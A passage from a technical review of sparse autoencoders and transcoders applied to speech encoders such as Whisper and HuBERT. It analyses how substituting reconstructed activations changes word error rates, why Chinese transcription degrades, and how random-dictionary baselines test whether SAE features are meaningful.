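| Whisper small | LibriSpeech test-other | 10.28 | 8.94 | −1.34 | 0.87 |
| Whisper small | FLEURS English | 9.60 | 8.81 | −0.79 | 0.92 |
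| Whisper small | FLEURS Chinese | 21.96 | 30.43 | +8.47 | 1.39 |
| Whisper small | AISHELL-1 | 26.98 | 36.04 | +9.06 | 1.34 |
| Whisper large-v3 | LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.11 | 6.55 | +4.44 | 3.10 |
| Whisper large-v3 | LibriSpeech test-other | 4.02 | 10.06 | +6.04 | 2.50 |
| Whisper large-v3 | FLEURS English | 5.75 | 11.55 | +5.80 | 2.01 |
| Whisper large-v3 | FLEURS Chinese | 9.29 | 19.09 | +9.80 | 2.05 |
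| Whisper large-v3 | AISHELL-1 | 10.54 | 21.05 | +10.51 | 2.00 |

One way to judge the loss is to find a weaker model with similar accuracy, much as Gao and colleagues expressed the damage to GPT-4 in terms of training compute. On test-clean and FLEURS English, large-v3 with the SAE made more errors than Whisper small without one. On test-other the two were about level, and on Chinese large-v3 stayed three to six points ahead. For English, the SAE thus reduced accuracy as much as switching to a model with 12 encoder layers instead of 32.

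The "with SAE" column above almost certainly gives the mean of 12 separate substitutions for Whisper small and 32 for large-v3, one per encoder layer, rather than the result for a single SAE. In the original table, the layer column for these rows contains only "avg", which the caption doesn't define, but the steering results fit a mean over all encoder layers. With steering, Whisper small had a test-clean WER of 123.95% at layer 1, 4.12% at layer 11 and 4.45% at layer 12, and the corresponding "avg" is 86.45%. For a mean over twelve layers, the other nine would have to average about 100%, which is plausible if steering ruined the transcripts at those layers. Another table in the paper also reports classifier scores as averages over layers.

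### What the average over layers hides

For Whisper small, the error rate on test-clean rises by an average of 0.17 points per layer, which adds up to about two points over the twelve layers. If no layer lowered the error rate, the worst layer can't have been above about 5.5%. Substitution therefore seems to do little harm to clean English at any layer. The uncertainty between layer 8 and layer 12 in *AudioSAE* also matters little for its main result, since either layer could give a small rise.

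For large-v3, the rise of 4.44 points adds up to 142 points over 32 layers, and very different patterns would produce that total:

- All 32 layers have a WER of 6.55%.
- Eight layers have about 20%, and the other 24 are unchanged at 2.11%.
- One layer has 144%, and the other 31 are unchanged.

An error rate of 144% is plausible for a decoder that gets stuck repeating itself. Steering at layer 1 of Whisper small gave a character error rate of 751% on the Chinese part of FLEURS. A single broken layer in large-v3 could therefore account for the entire increase in error rate.

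The steered runs suggest that the damage varies by layer. Aparin and colleagues report that large-v3, with an SAE in place and ten features shifted, had a WER on test-clean of 2.27% at layer 26 and 2.38% at layer 32, compared with 2.11% for the unmodified model. The reconstructions alone probably did no more harm than this, because shifting features adds a second disturbance, although the shift could also have offset some of the reconstruction errors. If both layers are near 2.3% without steering, the other 30 average 6.8%.

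A user of the large-v3 dictionaries can therefore expect a much better English transcript from layers 26 and 32 than the average implies. The paper has no substitution figures for the other layers, so it is unknown which of them are safe. Measuring this would take little work, since it only requires running each of the 32 dictionaries on a few hours of speech and reporting the error rate.

Replacing activations at two layers at once raised WER by more than the two separate increases combined. With SAEs at layers 26 and 32 together, WER on test-clean was 3.70%, 1.59 points above the original, while the separate runs added 0.16 and 0.27 points. Steering was weaker in the combined run, so stronger steering can't explain the difference. A likely cause is that the SAE at layer 32 was trained on normal activations but receives slightly abnormal ones when another SAE has replaced those at layer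 26. Anyone tracing a sound through features at several layers at once can expect errors to build up in this way.

Whisper small treated an average of 72.63% of speechless clips as speech without the SAE and 72.61% with it. This could mean that no layer had any effect, or that some layers raised the share while others lowered it. In large-v3, the average fell from 86.88% to 78.73%.

### Why large-v3 may have lost more

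The most obvious possible explanation is that both SAEs use the same k, which makes reconstruction harder for the larger encoder's SAE. Fifty active features equal 6.5% of the number of encoder dimensions in Whisper small but only 3.9% in large-v3.

This can't be the whole explanation, since k was also 50 at layers 26 and 32, where English transcripts barely changed. Those layers may need fewer features because the encoder has already discarded much of the acoustic detail. One could test whether k matters by training dictionaries for large-v3 with k = 83, which is 6.5% of its 1,280 dimensions. Another test, which needs no training, is to run the Whisper small dictionaries with 30 features per frame, or 3.9% of the dimensions, and see whether the error rate rises as it did in large-v3. This would somewhat exaggerate the effect, because an SAE trained with 50 features isn't optimized for 30.

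Training length is another possible explanation. The large-v3 dictionaries are wider but were trained on the same number of frames per step, so their average feature fired 12 times per step instead of 20.

The third possibility is that the later layers of large-v3 amplify small errors. Evidence for this comes from language models. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer language model, on reconstructions at eight layers. The original model's prediction loss was 5.3 bits per token. The loss rose to 15.7 bits with an SAE at layer 4, close to the 17.0 bits of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, but only to 6.2 bits with an SAE at layer 30.

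To separate poor reconstruction from amplification of the error in later layers, they compared the predictions that could be read from the activations of the original model and the model run on reconstructions, at the SAE's own layer and a few layers further on. With the SAE at layer 4 or 8, the predictions already differed noticeably at that layer, and the difference grew to more than 11 bits by the last layer compared. With the SAE at layer 24, 28 or 30, the difference started small and barely grew. So the early layers had both worse reconstructions and more amplification.

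These results may overstate the problem. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 largest features of every SAE, even if it had been trained differently, which could have made some reconstructions much worse. With reconstructed activations at layer 4, the model agreed with the original on the most likely next token less than 1% of the time, which suggests an almost total breakdown. They also found that the choice of layer mattered much less for GPT-2 small. The same is true of Whisper small, whose average across layers leaves little room for a bad layer. Large-v3 has 32 encoder layers, the same number of layers as Llama-3-8B, so an SAE near its start has many layers after it. If the problem comes from later layers amplifying reconstruction errors, large-v3's word error rate should be high for SAEs on early layers and fall steadily with depth.

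A different training objective might reduce the damage in either case. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists SAEs trained on the change in the model's output distribution instead of the squared error. For Whisper, that would mean comparing the decoder's token probabilities with and without the reconstruction. Each training step would then have to run the rest of the encoder and the decoder, which takes far more compute than calculating a squared error.

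### How a reconstruction can lower the error rate

On two of the three English test sets, Whisper small made fewer errors with the SAE's reconstructed activations than with the original ones. An SAE can't add information about the speech, so the improvement must have another cause.

Shifting SAE features doesn't explain why Whisper small's English transcripts improved under steering, though Aparin and colleagues suggested that steering moves activations towards a region better suited to speech. Substituting the reconstructed activations without steering lowered the WER on test-other from 10.28% to 8.94%. With steering, it was 9.06% at layer 11 and 11.34% at layer 12. On test-clean, every reported form of steering raised Whisper small's WER, with or without the SAE.

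The reconstruction itself could still act as a filter. The autoencoder's features come from common patterns in the training audio, so reconstruction may drop some noise that doesn't fit any of them. That would help most on harder recordings, which matches Whisper small's improvement on test-other and lack of improvement on test-clean. It doesn't match large-v3, whose word error rate on test-other rose from 4.02% to 10.06%, unless the damage from reconstruction outweighed any benefit from filtering.

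A few runaway transcripts would explain the improvement more simply. Aparin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the decoder always picked the most likely token. Whisper's usual transcription routine retries at a higher temperature when it detects repetitive text, but a fixed temperature disables the retry. A decoder that starts to repeat itself will then continue until it reaches its limit, 224 tokens by default.

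The improvement on test-other is 1.34% of about 52,300 words, or 700 words. Three or four of the 2,939 transcripts, each with some 200 repeated words, would add as many errors. Almost any small disturbance can stop a repetition loop, since a slightly different probability early in the sentence leads to a different continuation. This fits the results for steering without an SAE, where adding a fixed vector to every frame lowered the error rate on test-other to 8.75% at layer 12 and 9.33% at layer 9, and improved FLEURS English at all three of the layers reported separately. Such different changes are unlikely to have all made speech clearer, but they could all have broken the same loops.

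Capping each recording's errors at its number of words, as Xiang and colleagues did, would show whether the improvement came from loops. If the improvement remains, the SAE probably helps with ordinary recognition errors.

The large increases in word error rate for large-v3 might come from a few recordings where the reconstruction made the transcript loop, or from many small errors spread over all recordings. The difference matters because looping transcripts can be detected and discarded, whereas scattered wrong words are hard to find without a reference transcript.

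### Chinese

Running Whisper small on reconstructed activations lowered its word error rate on the English part of FLEURS by 0.79 points and raised it on the Chinese part by 8.47 points. FLEURS allows the fairest comparison between the two languages because both parts contain read sentences from one collection. Aparin and colleagues attribute the rise in Chinese errors to the SAE's training audio, which they say contained no Chinese speech.

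The dictionary may have been trained on some Mandarin. One of the smaller training collections, ESD, contains emotional speech in both English and Mandarin. Aparin and colleagues refer elsewhere to its "English part" but don't say which part they trained on. ESD made up only about 0.4% of the training activations, so at most a very small share of them came from Mandarin speech.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, where the first two vary in both languages and the third is always 0 in English but distinguishes two Mandarin sounds. An SAE trained on English learns no feature for the third number, because it never has to reconstruct a nonzero value there. Given a Mandarin frame of (2, 1, 1.5), it returns (2, 1, 0), which loses the difference between the two sounds. Tone may be a real example. Mandarin uses the pitch of a syllable to distinguish words, while English uses pitch mainly for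 emphasis and intonation, so a feature for exactly how pitch changes within a syllable is less useful for reconstructing English activations.

The large-v3 averages support this explanation less clearly. Chinese error rates doubled, but so did the error rate on FLEURS English, and the rate on LibriSpeech, also English, rose by a larger factor. On FLEURS, the error rate rose 4 points more for Chinese than for English, compared with about 9 points more in Whisper small. If several layers of large-v3 fail for every language, they raise all the averages and mask the effect of the language.

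The steered runs avoid this problem because each row describes one layer. With the same dictionary and the same ten features shifted at layer 26 of large-v3, English WER on FLEURS rose only from 5.75% to 6.05%, while the Chinese character error rate rose from 9.29% to 21.47% on FLEURS and from 10.54% to 26.61% on AISHELL-1. Part of the increase may come from the shift, which Aparin and colleagues tuned mainly on clips without speech. A run without steering at this layer would separate the effect of the shift from that of reconstruction, but it is again missing.

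The Chinese error rate could also rise without any loss of speech sounds. Whisper can write Mandarin in simplified or traditional characters, and if the reference is in simplified characters, a correct transcript in traditional ones is scored as having many errors. The SAE could make Whisper switch script more often. Whisper also identifies the language from the encoder's output before transcribing, unless the user sets it. If the SAE makes Mandarin look more like another language, Whisper could transcribe it in that language, with an error rate near 100%. Aparin and colleagues used default decoding options apart from the temperature and the search method, and don't mention the script or the language setting.

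Steering large-v3 at layer 32 without any SAE lowered the error rate on FLEURS Chinese from 9.29% to 5.62% but raised it on AISHELL-1 from 10.54% to 14.21%. A real change in how well Whisper recognises Mandarin should move both rates in the same direction, which suggests that a switch in script, or something similar, contributes to the changes in error rate.

Three checks would distinguish these explanations. Converting all transcripts to simplified characters and fixing the language to Chinese would remove both side effects. Measuring squared error separately on Mandarin and English frames with the released dictionaries would show whether Mandarin activations are harder to reconstruct. Testing a language such as German, which is also rare or absent in the training speech but has no competing scripts, would show whether the problem is specific to Chinese. Aparin and colleagues leave multilingual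 training, which would address the mismatch itself, to future work.

### Two baselines for one model

On test-clean, unmodified Whisper small has a WER of 5.1% in *AudioSAE* and 3.50% in the hallucination paper. This difference of 1.6 points, or about 840 words, is several times larger than the effect of the SAE in either paper.

Text standardisation is the most likely cause. LibriSpeech references spell out "mister", while Whisper writes "Mr.". Thorough standardisation treats the two as the same word, but if only punctuation and capital letters are removed, every "Mr." counts as an error. The papers don't describe their standardisation, so this is a guess. Decoding settings, which the hallucination paper specifies but *AudioSAE* doesn't, could also contribute.

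Word error rate also depends on the averaging method. If one recording has one error in 4 words and another has one error in 40, the mean of the two rates is 13.8%, but the pooled rate is 2 errors in 44 words, or 4.5%. Averaging over recordings gives short ones more weight than pooling does, so the two results usually differ.

None of this invalidates the comparisons within each paper. If 840 of the errors are spellings like "Mr.", they appear with and without the SAE and cancel out in the difference. But the lower word error rate in the later paper (3.67%, against 5.2% in *AudioSAE*) doesn't show that substituting reconstructed activations became less harmful. The added error is similar in both, at 0.1 points in *AudioSAE* and 0.17 in the later paper.

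### A "WER recovered" score

Studies of language models often turn the damage from substitution into a score between 0 and 1. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports the "CE-loss recovered" next to the reconstruction error, where CE-loss is the cross-entropy prediction loss. The idea is to compare the substituted model with the original at one end and a model whose activations carry no information at the other. The equivalent for Whisper would be:

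WER recovered = (WER_mean − WER_SAE) / (WER_mean − WER_original)

WER_mean is the baseline word error rate, measured by replacing every frame's activation at the chosen layer with the average activation over a large set of recordings, so that the decoder receives nothing specific to the recording. A score of 1 means that the SAE does not raise the word error rate, and 0 means that it is no better than the average activation. The mean is a better baseline than the zeros Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, because an SAE can output the mean from its bias alone, with no active features, and that should not raise its score. The average should cover only frames with sound, since padding would otherwise dominate it.

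The table applies the formula to invented error rates for an original model with a WER of 4%.

| | WER with the SAE | Score if the floor is 100% | Score if the floor is 250% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good SAE | 5% | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| Poor SAE | 14% | 0.896 | 0.959 |

The poor SAE more than triples the number of errors and still scores about 0.9, because the floor is so far from normal performance that any usable transcript gets a high score. The floor also depends on what the decoder does with meaningless input. If the decoder writes nothing, the WER is 100%. If it loops, the WER could be 250% or more, and the same SAE would score higher with no gain in accuracy. Capping each recording's errors at its number of words stops looping from raising the score, but any usable transcript still scores high.

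Neither *AudioSAE* nor the hallucination paper reports this score or an error rate for mean activations. If that error rate is assumed to be 100%, large-v3's average across layers on test-clean would score 0.955, which looks like a minor loss even though the number of errors tripled. Whisper small on test-other would score 1.015 because its error rate fell. A score above 1 looks like a calculation mistake and would need an explanation each time.

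The score is still useful for comparing layers, because losing all information may do more harm at some layers than at others, and the floor accounts for this. It should be reported with the two raw error rates and the number of added errors per 100 words, which are easier to understand. For large-v3 on test-clean, "4.4 more errors per 100 words" is clearer than "95.5% recovered".

### Running the test on HuBERT

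Running this test on HuBERT requires adding a recognition layer. Hsu and colleagues added one, but they also fine-tuned the transformer layers. This changed the activations, so a dictionary trained on the original HuBERT's activations may no longer fit them.

To use the existing dictionaries, one would freeze the original HuBERT and use transcribed speech to train only a new layer that scores letters from the last layer's activations. One could then substitute the reconstructions at any of the twelve layers and run the remaining layers and the new one unchanged. The new layer should not be trained on reconstructions, because it would adapt to their flaws, as the classifiers in *AudioSAE* did. This recogniser would probably make more errors than a fully trained one, so its baseline word error rate would be higher than Whisper's, and only the increase caused by the SAE should be compared between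 the two encoders.

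## HuBERT's last layer and an audit of seven encoders: whether good reconstruction means useful features

Most of the researchers who trained these dictionaries used reconstruction error to choose a setting, assuming that an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found meaningful features. But an SAE might also reconstruct well from directions that correspond to nothing a person would recognise.

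### Ten features from HuBERT's last layer

In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models* (IJCNLP-AACL student workshop, 2025), Parra trained an SAE on the MLP output of the last of HuBERT large's 24 layers and looked for features that correspond to speech sounds. The dictionary therefore describes the MLP's update to the residual stream, not the whole activation.

Parra trained the SAE on 762,438 frames, or about 4.2 hours, from 4,620 TIMIT recordings. One AudioSAE run used over 650 times as many frames. Parra's frame count is about 7% higher than the length of the recordings implies, perhaps because Parra padded them to process several at once. The SAE had 4,096 features, an expansion factor of 4, and an L1 penalty meant to leave about 3% of the features active, or roughly 120 per frame. Parra compared three penalty strengths and chose one partly by how good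 its features looked. The squared error on test data was nearly the same for all three (0.46 to 0.48), but one can't tell whether that is a good reconstruction without the variance of the activations.

To see whether the features respond to speech sounds, Parra took the ten whose values varied most and marked the frames on which each exceeded its own 99th percentile. The marks came in bursts, which Parra compares to the spikes of neurons. This is weak evidence, because any feature exceeds its own 99th percentile on 1% of frames. Bursts are also expected, because neighbouring frames are so similar that even a random direction would have high values on several frames in a row.

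Two further tests used phonological classes such as vowels, stops and silence. Parra clustered the SAE's outputs, and four clusters were more strongly associated with particular classes than the rest. Parra also averaged each of the ten features over all frames of each class. Four features had higher averages for affricates, the sounds at the start of "chip" and "jump", and others had higher averages for stops than for vowels. Three features were active in every class, and Parra concludes that the features are only partly specific.

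The paper has no baseline for any of these tests, although the neurons in HuBERT's last MLP could have served as one. The MLP's output is already a weighted sum of 4,096 directions, one per neuron, and the SAE has the same number of features. Running the same tests on the neurons would have shown whether the SAE improved on them. Parra also used a version of HuBERT fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech. The last layer of that model feeds directly into the letter scores, so any method would probably find some alignment with speech sounds there.

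### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. In the usual form, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes, it reads the input h of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output h′ through a small number of active features:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder approximates one step of the model's computation. Researchers can therefore use transcoder features to trace how features in one layer contribute to features in a later one.

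Predicting a different target may also help transcoders find the right features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares them with SAEs on an artificial MLP with 8,192 known features. It scores each method by the highest cosine similarity between each true direction and any learned one, averaged over the true directions. The SAEs scored between 0.365 and 0.469 in every configuration, although they could have represented the true features exactly. The transcoders did better on every measure. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* (2026) found transcoders comparable to SAEs or modestly better at the same L0. For language models, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work in which transcoder features scored higher on interpretability, on average, than SAE features.

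### An audit of seven audio encoders

In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues applied both methods to seven frozen audio encoders. They presented the work in July 2026 at *Learning to Listen*, an ICML workshop on machine learning for audio. Reviewers assessed submissions of up to four pages, but the workshop doesn't archive them, so this result is preliminary.

Their transcoders predict the next layer's activation from the current one and explain up to 99.8% of its variance (R² = 0.998). This is less impressive if the layers are points on the residual stream, because the next activation is then the current one plus an update, and a transcoder can score well by copying its input when the update is small. A single dominant direction can also inflate a transcoder's R², just as it can make an SAE's reconstruction error look better.

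Batra and colleagues also measured how many features are class-monosemantic, which presumably means that they respond to only one class of labelled audio, such as dog barks. "Class-monosemantic routing" would then be a path from such a feature in one layer to one in the next. They found no such routing in Whisper-S, presumably Whisper small. Across the layer transitions they stored, explained variance had a correlation of only 0.123 with monosemanticity, so a linear relation between the two accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in monosemanticity.

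The low correlation doesn't prove that R² and monosemanticity are unrelated. If most transcoders have an R² close to 1, R² varies little, so the correlation will be low even if very bad transcoders have very bad features. There may also be too few transitions to estimate the correlation precisely. If each of the seven encoders had twelve layers, there would be at most 77 transitions, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.34. The correlation is still low enough to rule out using R² as a stand-in for interpretability among transcoders that all predict well.

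The zero for Whisper-S also depends on the labels. A feature for "th" responds to one speech sound, but it counts as polysemantic if the classes are emotions or kinds of sound, because it fires in angry speech, calm speech and probably songs. Whisper was trained to transcribe, so most of its specific features may well be of this kind. In Aparin and colleagues' phoneme test on Whisper small, active features had the right label on 92% of frames, which is consistent with this, although the test was generous.

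### Stable embeddings and features that stop firing

Batra and colleagues corrupted the audio in controlled ways. Whisper-S's embeddings kept nearly the same direction, but the sparse features that mattered for classification stopped firing, and Whisper-S's score fell more than any other encoder's.

The two findings are compatible because a sparse feature has a threshold. Suppose a clean activation is (10, 1), and a feature reads the second number and fires above 0.8. If noise changes the activation to (10, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.999, but the feature is off. Someone who checks only embedding similarity would conclude that the encoder is robust to the noise. Some of the fragility could also come from the SAE, since a classifier on the raw activation still receives the 0.6 and may still be right. The fragility should therefore be attributed to Whisper only after comparing the drop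 in performance for a classifier on SAE features with the drop for one on raw activations.

Batra and colleagues removed features and measured the effect on the evidence for a label. In CLAP-HTSAT, an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions, this evidence was concentrated in about eight SAE features on average. In the speech encoders, it was spread over larger and less specific sets. In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues had to remove 19% to 27% of the features to erase a concept, or roughly 1,200 to 1,700 of the 6,144 in the dictionary. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since a few features can hold most of the evidence for a label while hundreds of others still hold traces of it. But both results suggest that switching off a handful of features in a speech encoder will often leave much of a concept in place.

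### 71% of the variance and 9% of the features

The true features of a real encoder are unknown, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations instead. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the right number of features and L0, and looked for each true direction among the learned ones.

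In the more realistic version, the most common feature fired on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about one in 316,000. All four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested variant called Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The high explained variance is less surprising given how unevenly features fire. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings. An SAE that learns only those features can explain most of the variance and approximate some of the rest with mixtures of them. This is bad for speech, because sneezes, sobs and unusual speech sounds are among the rare features it would miss. A feature that fires on one frame in 316,000 appears once in about 1.8 hours of audio.

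AudioSAE uses BatchTopK, which recovered 3 of the 3,200 true features in artificial data where all features were equally common, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active features for every input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. But this doesn't show that TopK is the better choice for Whisper, since its advantage didn't carry over to the language models they tested next. The artificial data is also crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with 50 in 768 in AudioSAE's dictionaries for Whisper small. However, the number of true features in a speech frame is unknown.

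### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the dictionary stays random. If a score measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, the random versions should do much worse on it. They used three:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. Only the encoder learns when to use them.
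- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions, which may move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. That allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder directions, so chance largely decides which inputs activate a feature. The thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For the probing score, a classifier has to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single feature that best separates examples with and without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing the language people speak there.

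| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model write a description of each feature and then guess from the description which texts activate it. The guesses were right 90% of the time for the trained dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

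They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, which is somewhat too strong. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each score, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, but no single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every score. Across all their settings, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

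The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline can still learn a lot. Even so, a stricter limit of 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68. The fully frozen versions learned much less, but their probing scores were still well above chance. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will separate almost any two groups of texts by luck.

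### Running the baselines on speech

All three baselines change only the SAE, so they would work on a speech encoder without modification. For one layer of Whisper small, one would train four dictionaries on the same frames in the same order, one fully trained and three with frozen parts. Korznikov and colleagues recommend using several random seeds, comparing each score separately, and drawing the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution that matches the spread of the real activations. In Whisper, one should exclude padding frames when estimating that spread, or many of the random directions will mostly reflect padding.

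Baselines matter most for speech tests that search for the best feature, such as Aparin and colleagues' search for laughter and whispering detectors. A random dictionary may also do well on their lenient phoneme test. Running both tests on a frozen encoder would show how much of each score comes from the search.

The automatic descriptions rely on a language model reading text, so they need a replacement, and a listening test would work. People could listen to a mix of clips from trained and frozen features, without knowing which is which, and give a label. Reid and Sadov labelled features by ear without such a control. Parra's tests would be the easiest to repeat, since they need only four hours of audio and one layer.

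Another useful control is an encoder with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found features even in untrained language models. The risk of mistaking such features for learned ones may be greater with sound, because silence, vowels and hissing consonants already look different in Whisper's input spectrogram. An SAE on an untrained Whisper might therefore find features that a listener could label.

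Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or make claims about them, but the same baselines would suit the transcoders of Batra and colleagues particularly well. If a transcoder with a frozen random decoder also had an R² near 0.99, we could infer little from the high R² about what the trained transcoders had learned.

### Stability, substitution and use

Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A defender of speech dictionaries could offer at least three kinds of evidence, which differ in strength.

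Stability across seeds is the hardest measure for a random dictionary to score well on. Two frozen decoders with different seeds have unrelated directions. Even with soft-frozen decoders, if both runs turn a direction as far as they can towards the same feature, the resulting directions have a similarity of only about 0.36, so a feature that recurs must depend partly on the activations. By this measure, HuBERT's layer 10, where 70% of the features recur on speech, looks much better than layer 1, where 7% do. The layer 1 figure would fit what Korznikov and colleagues call lazy training, in which an SAE's reconstruction improves quickly while its directions stay near their random start. However, Aparin and colleagues match features by when they fire, not by direction, and random features might all fire on the same silences. The comparison should therefore include frozen dictionaries scored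 in the same way.

Replacing activations with their reconstructions gives weaker evidence that the features are useful. Whisper small transcribes clean English almost as well from reconstructions as from the original activations, but this tests the sum of the active features, not each one individually. In Gemma, the soft-frozen decoder's reconstructions degraded the model about as little as those of a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU type. A good transcript is therefore necessary for some uses of a dictionary, but it doesn't show that the individual features are useful.

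Some features are also useful. Shifting 25 of them sharply reduced how often Whisper small mistook noise for speech, and Pluth and colleagues found a feature that detects Spanish speakers with a precision of 99.2%. The second result is harder to attribute to luck, because their dictionary had only 200 features to search. The first may not depend on training the SAE, because the editing scores in Gemma show that a partly random dictionary can also steer a model. Choosing 25 features from a frozen dictionary by the same procedure and shifting them by a tuned amount would show how much the training contributed. If the frozen dictionary did equally well, the method would still reduce hallucinations, but its features could no longer be said to explain why Whisper hallucinates.
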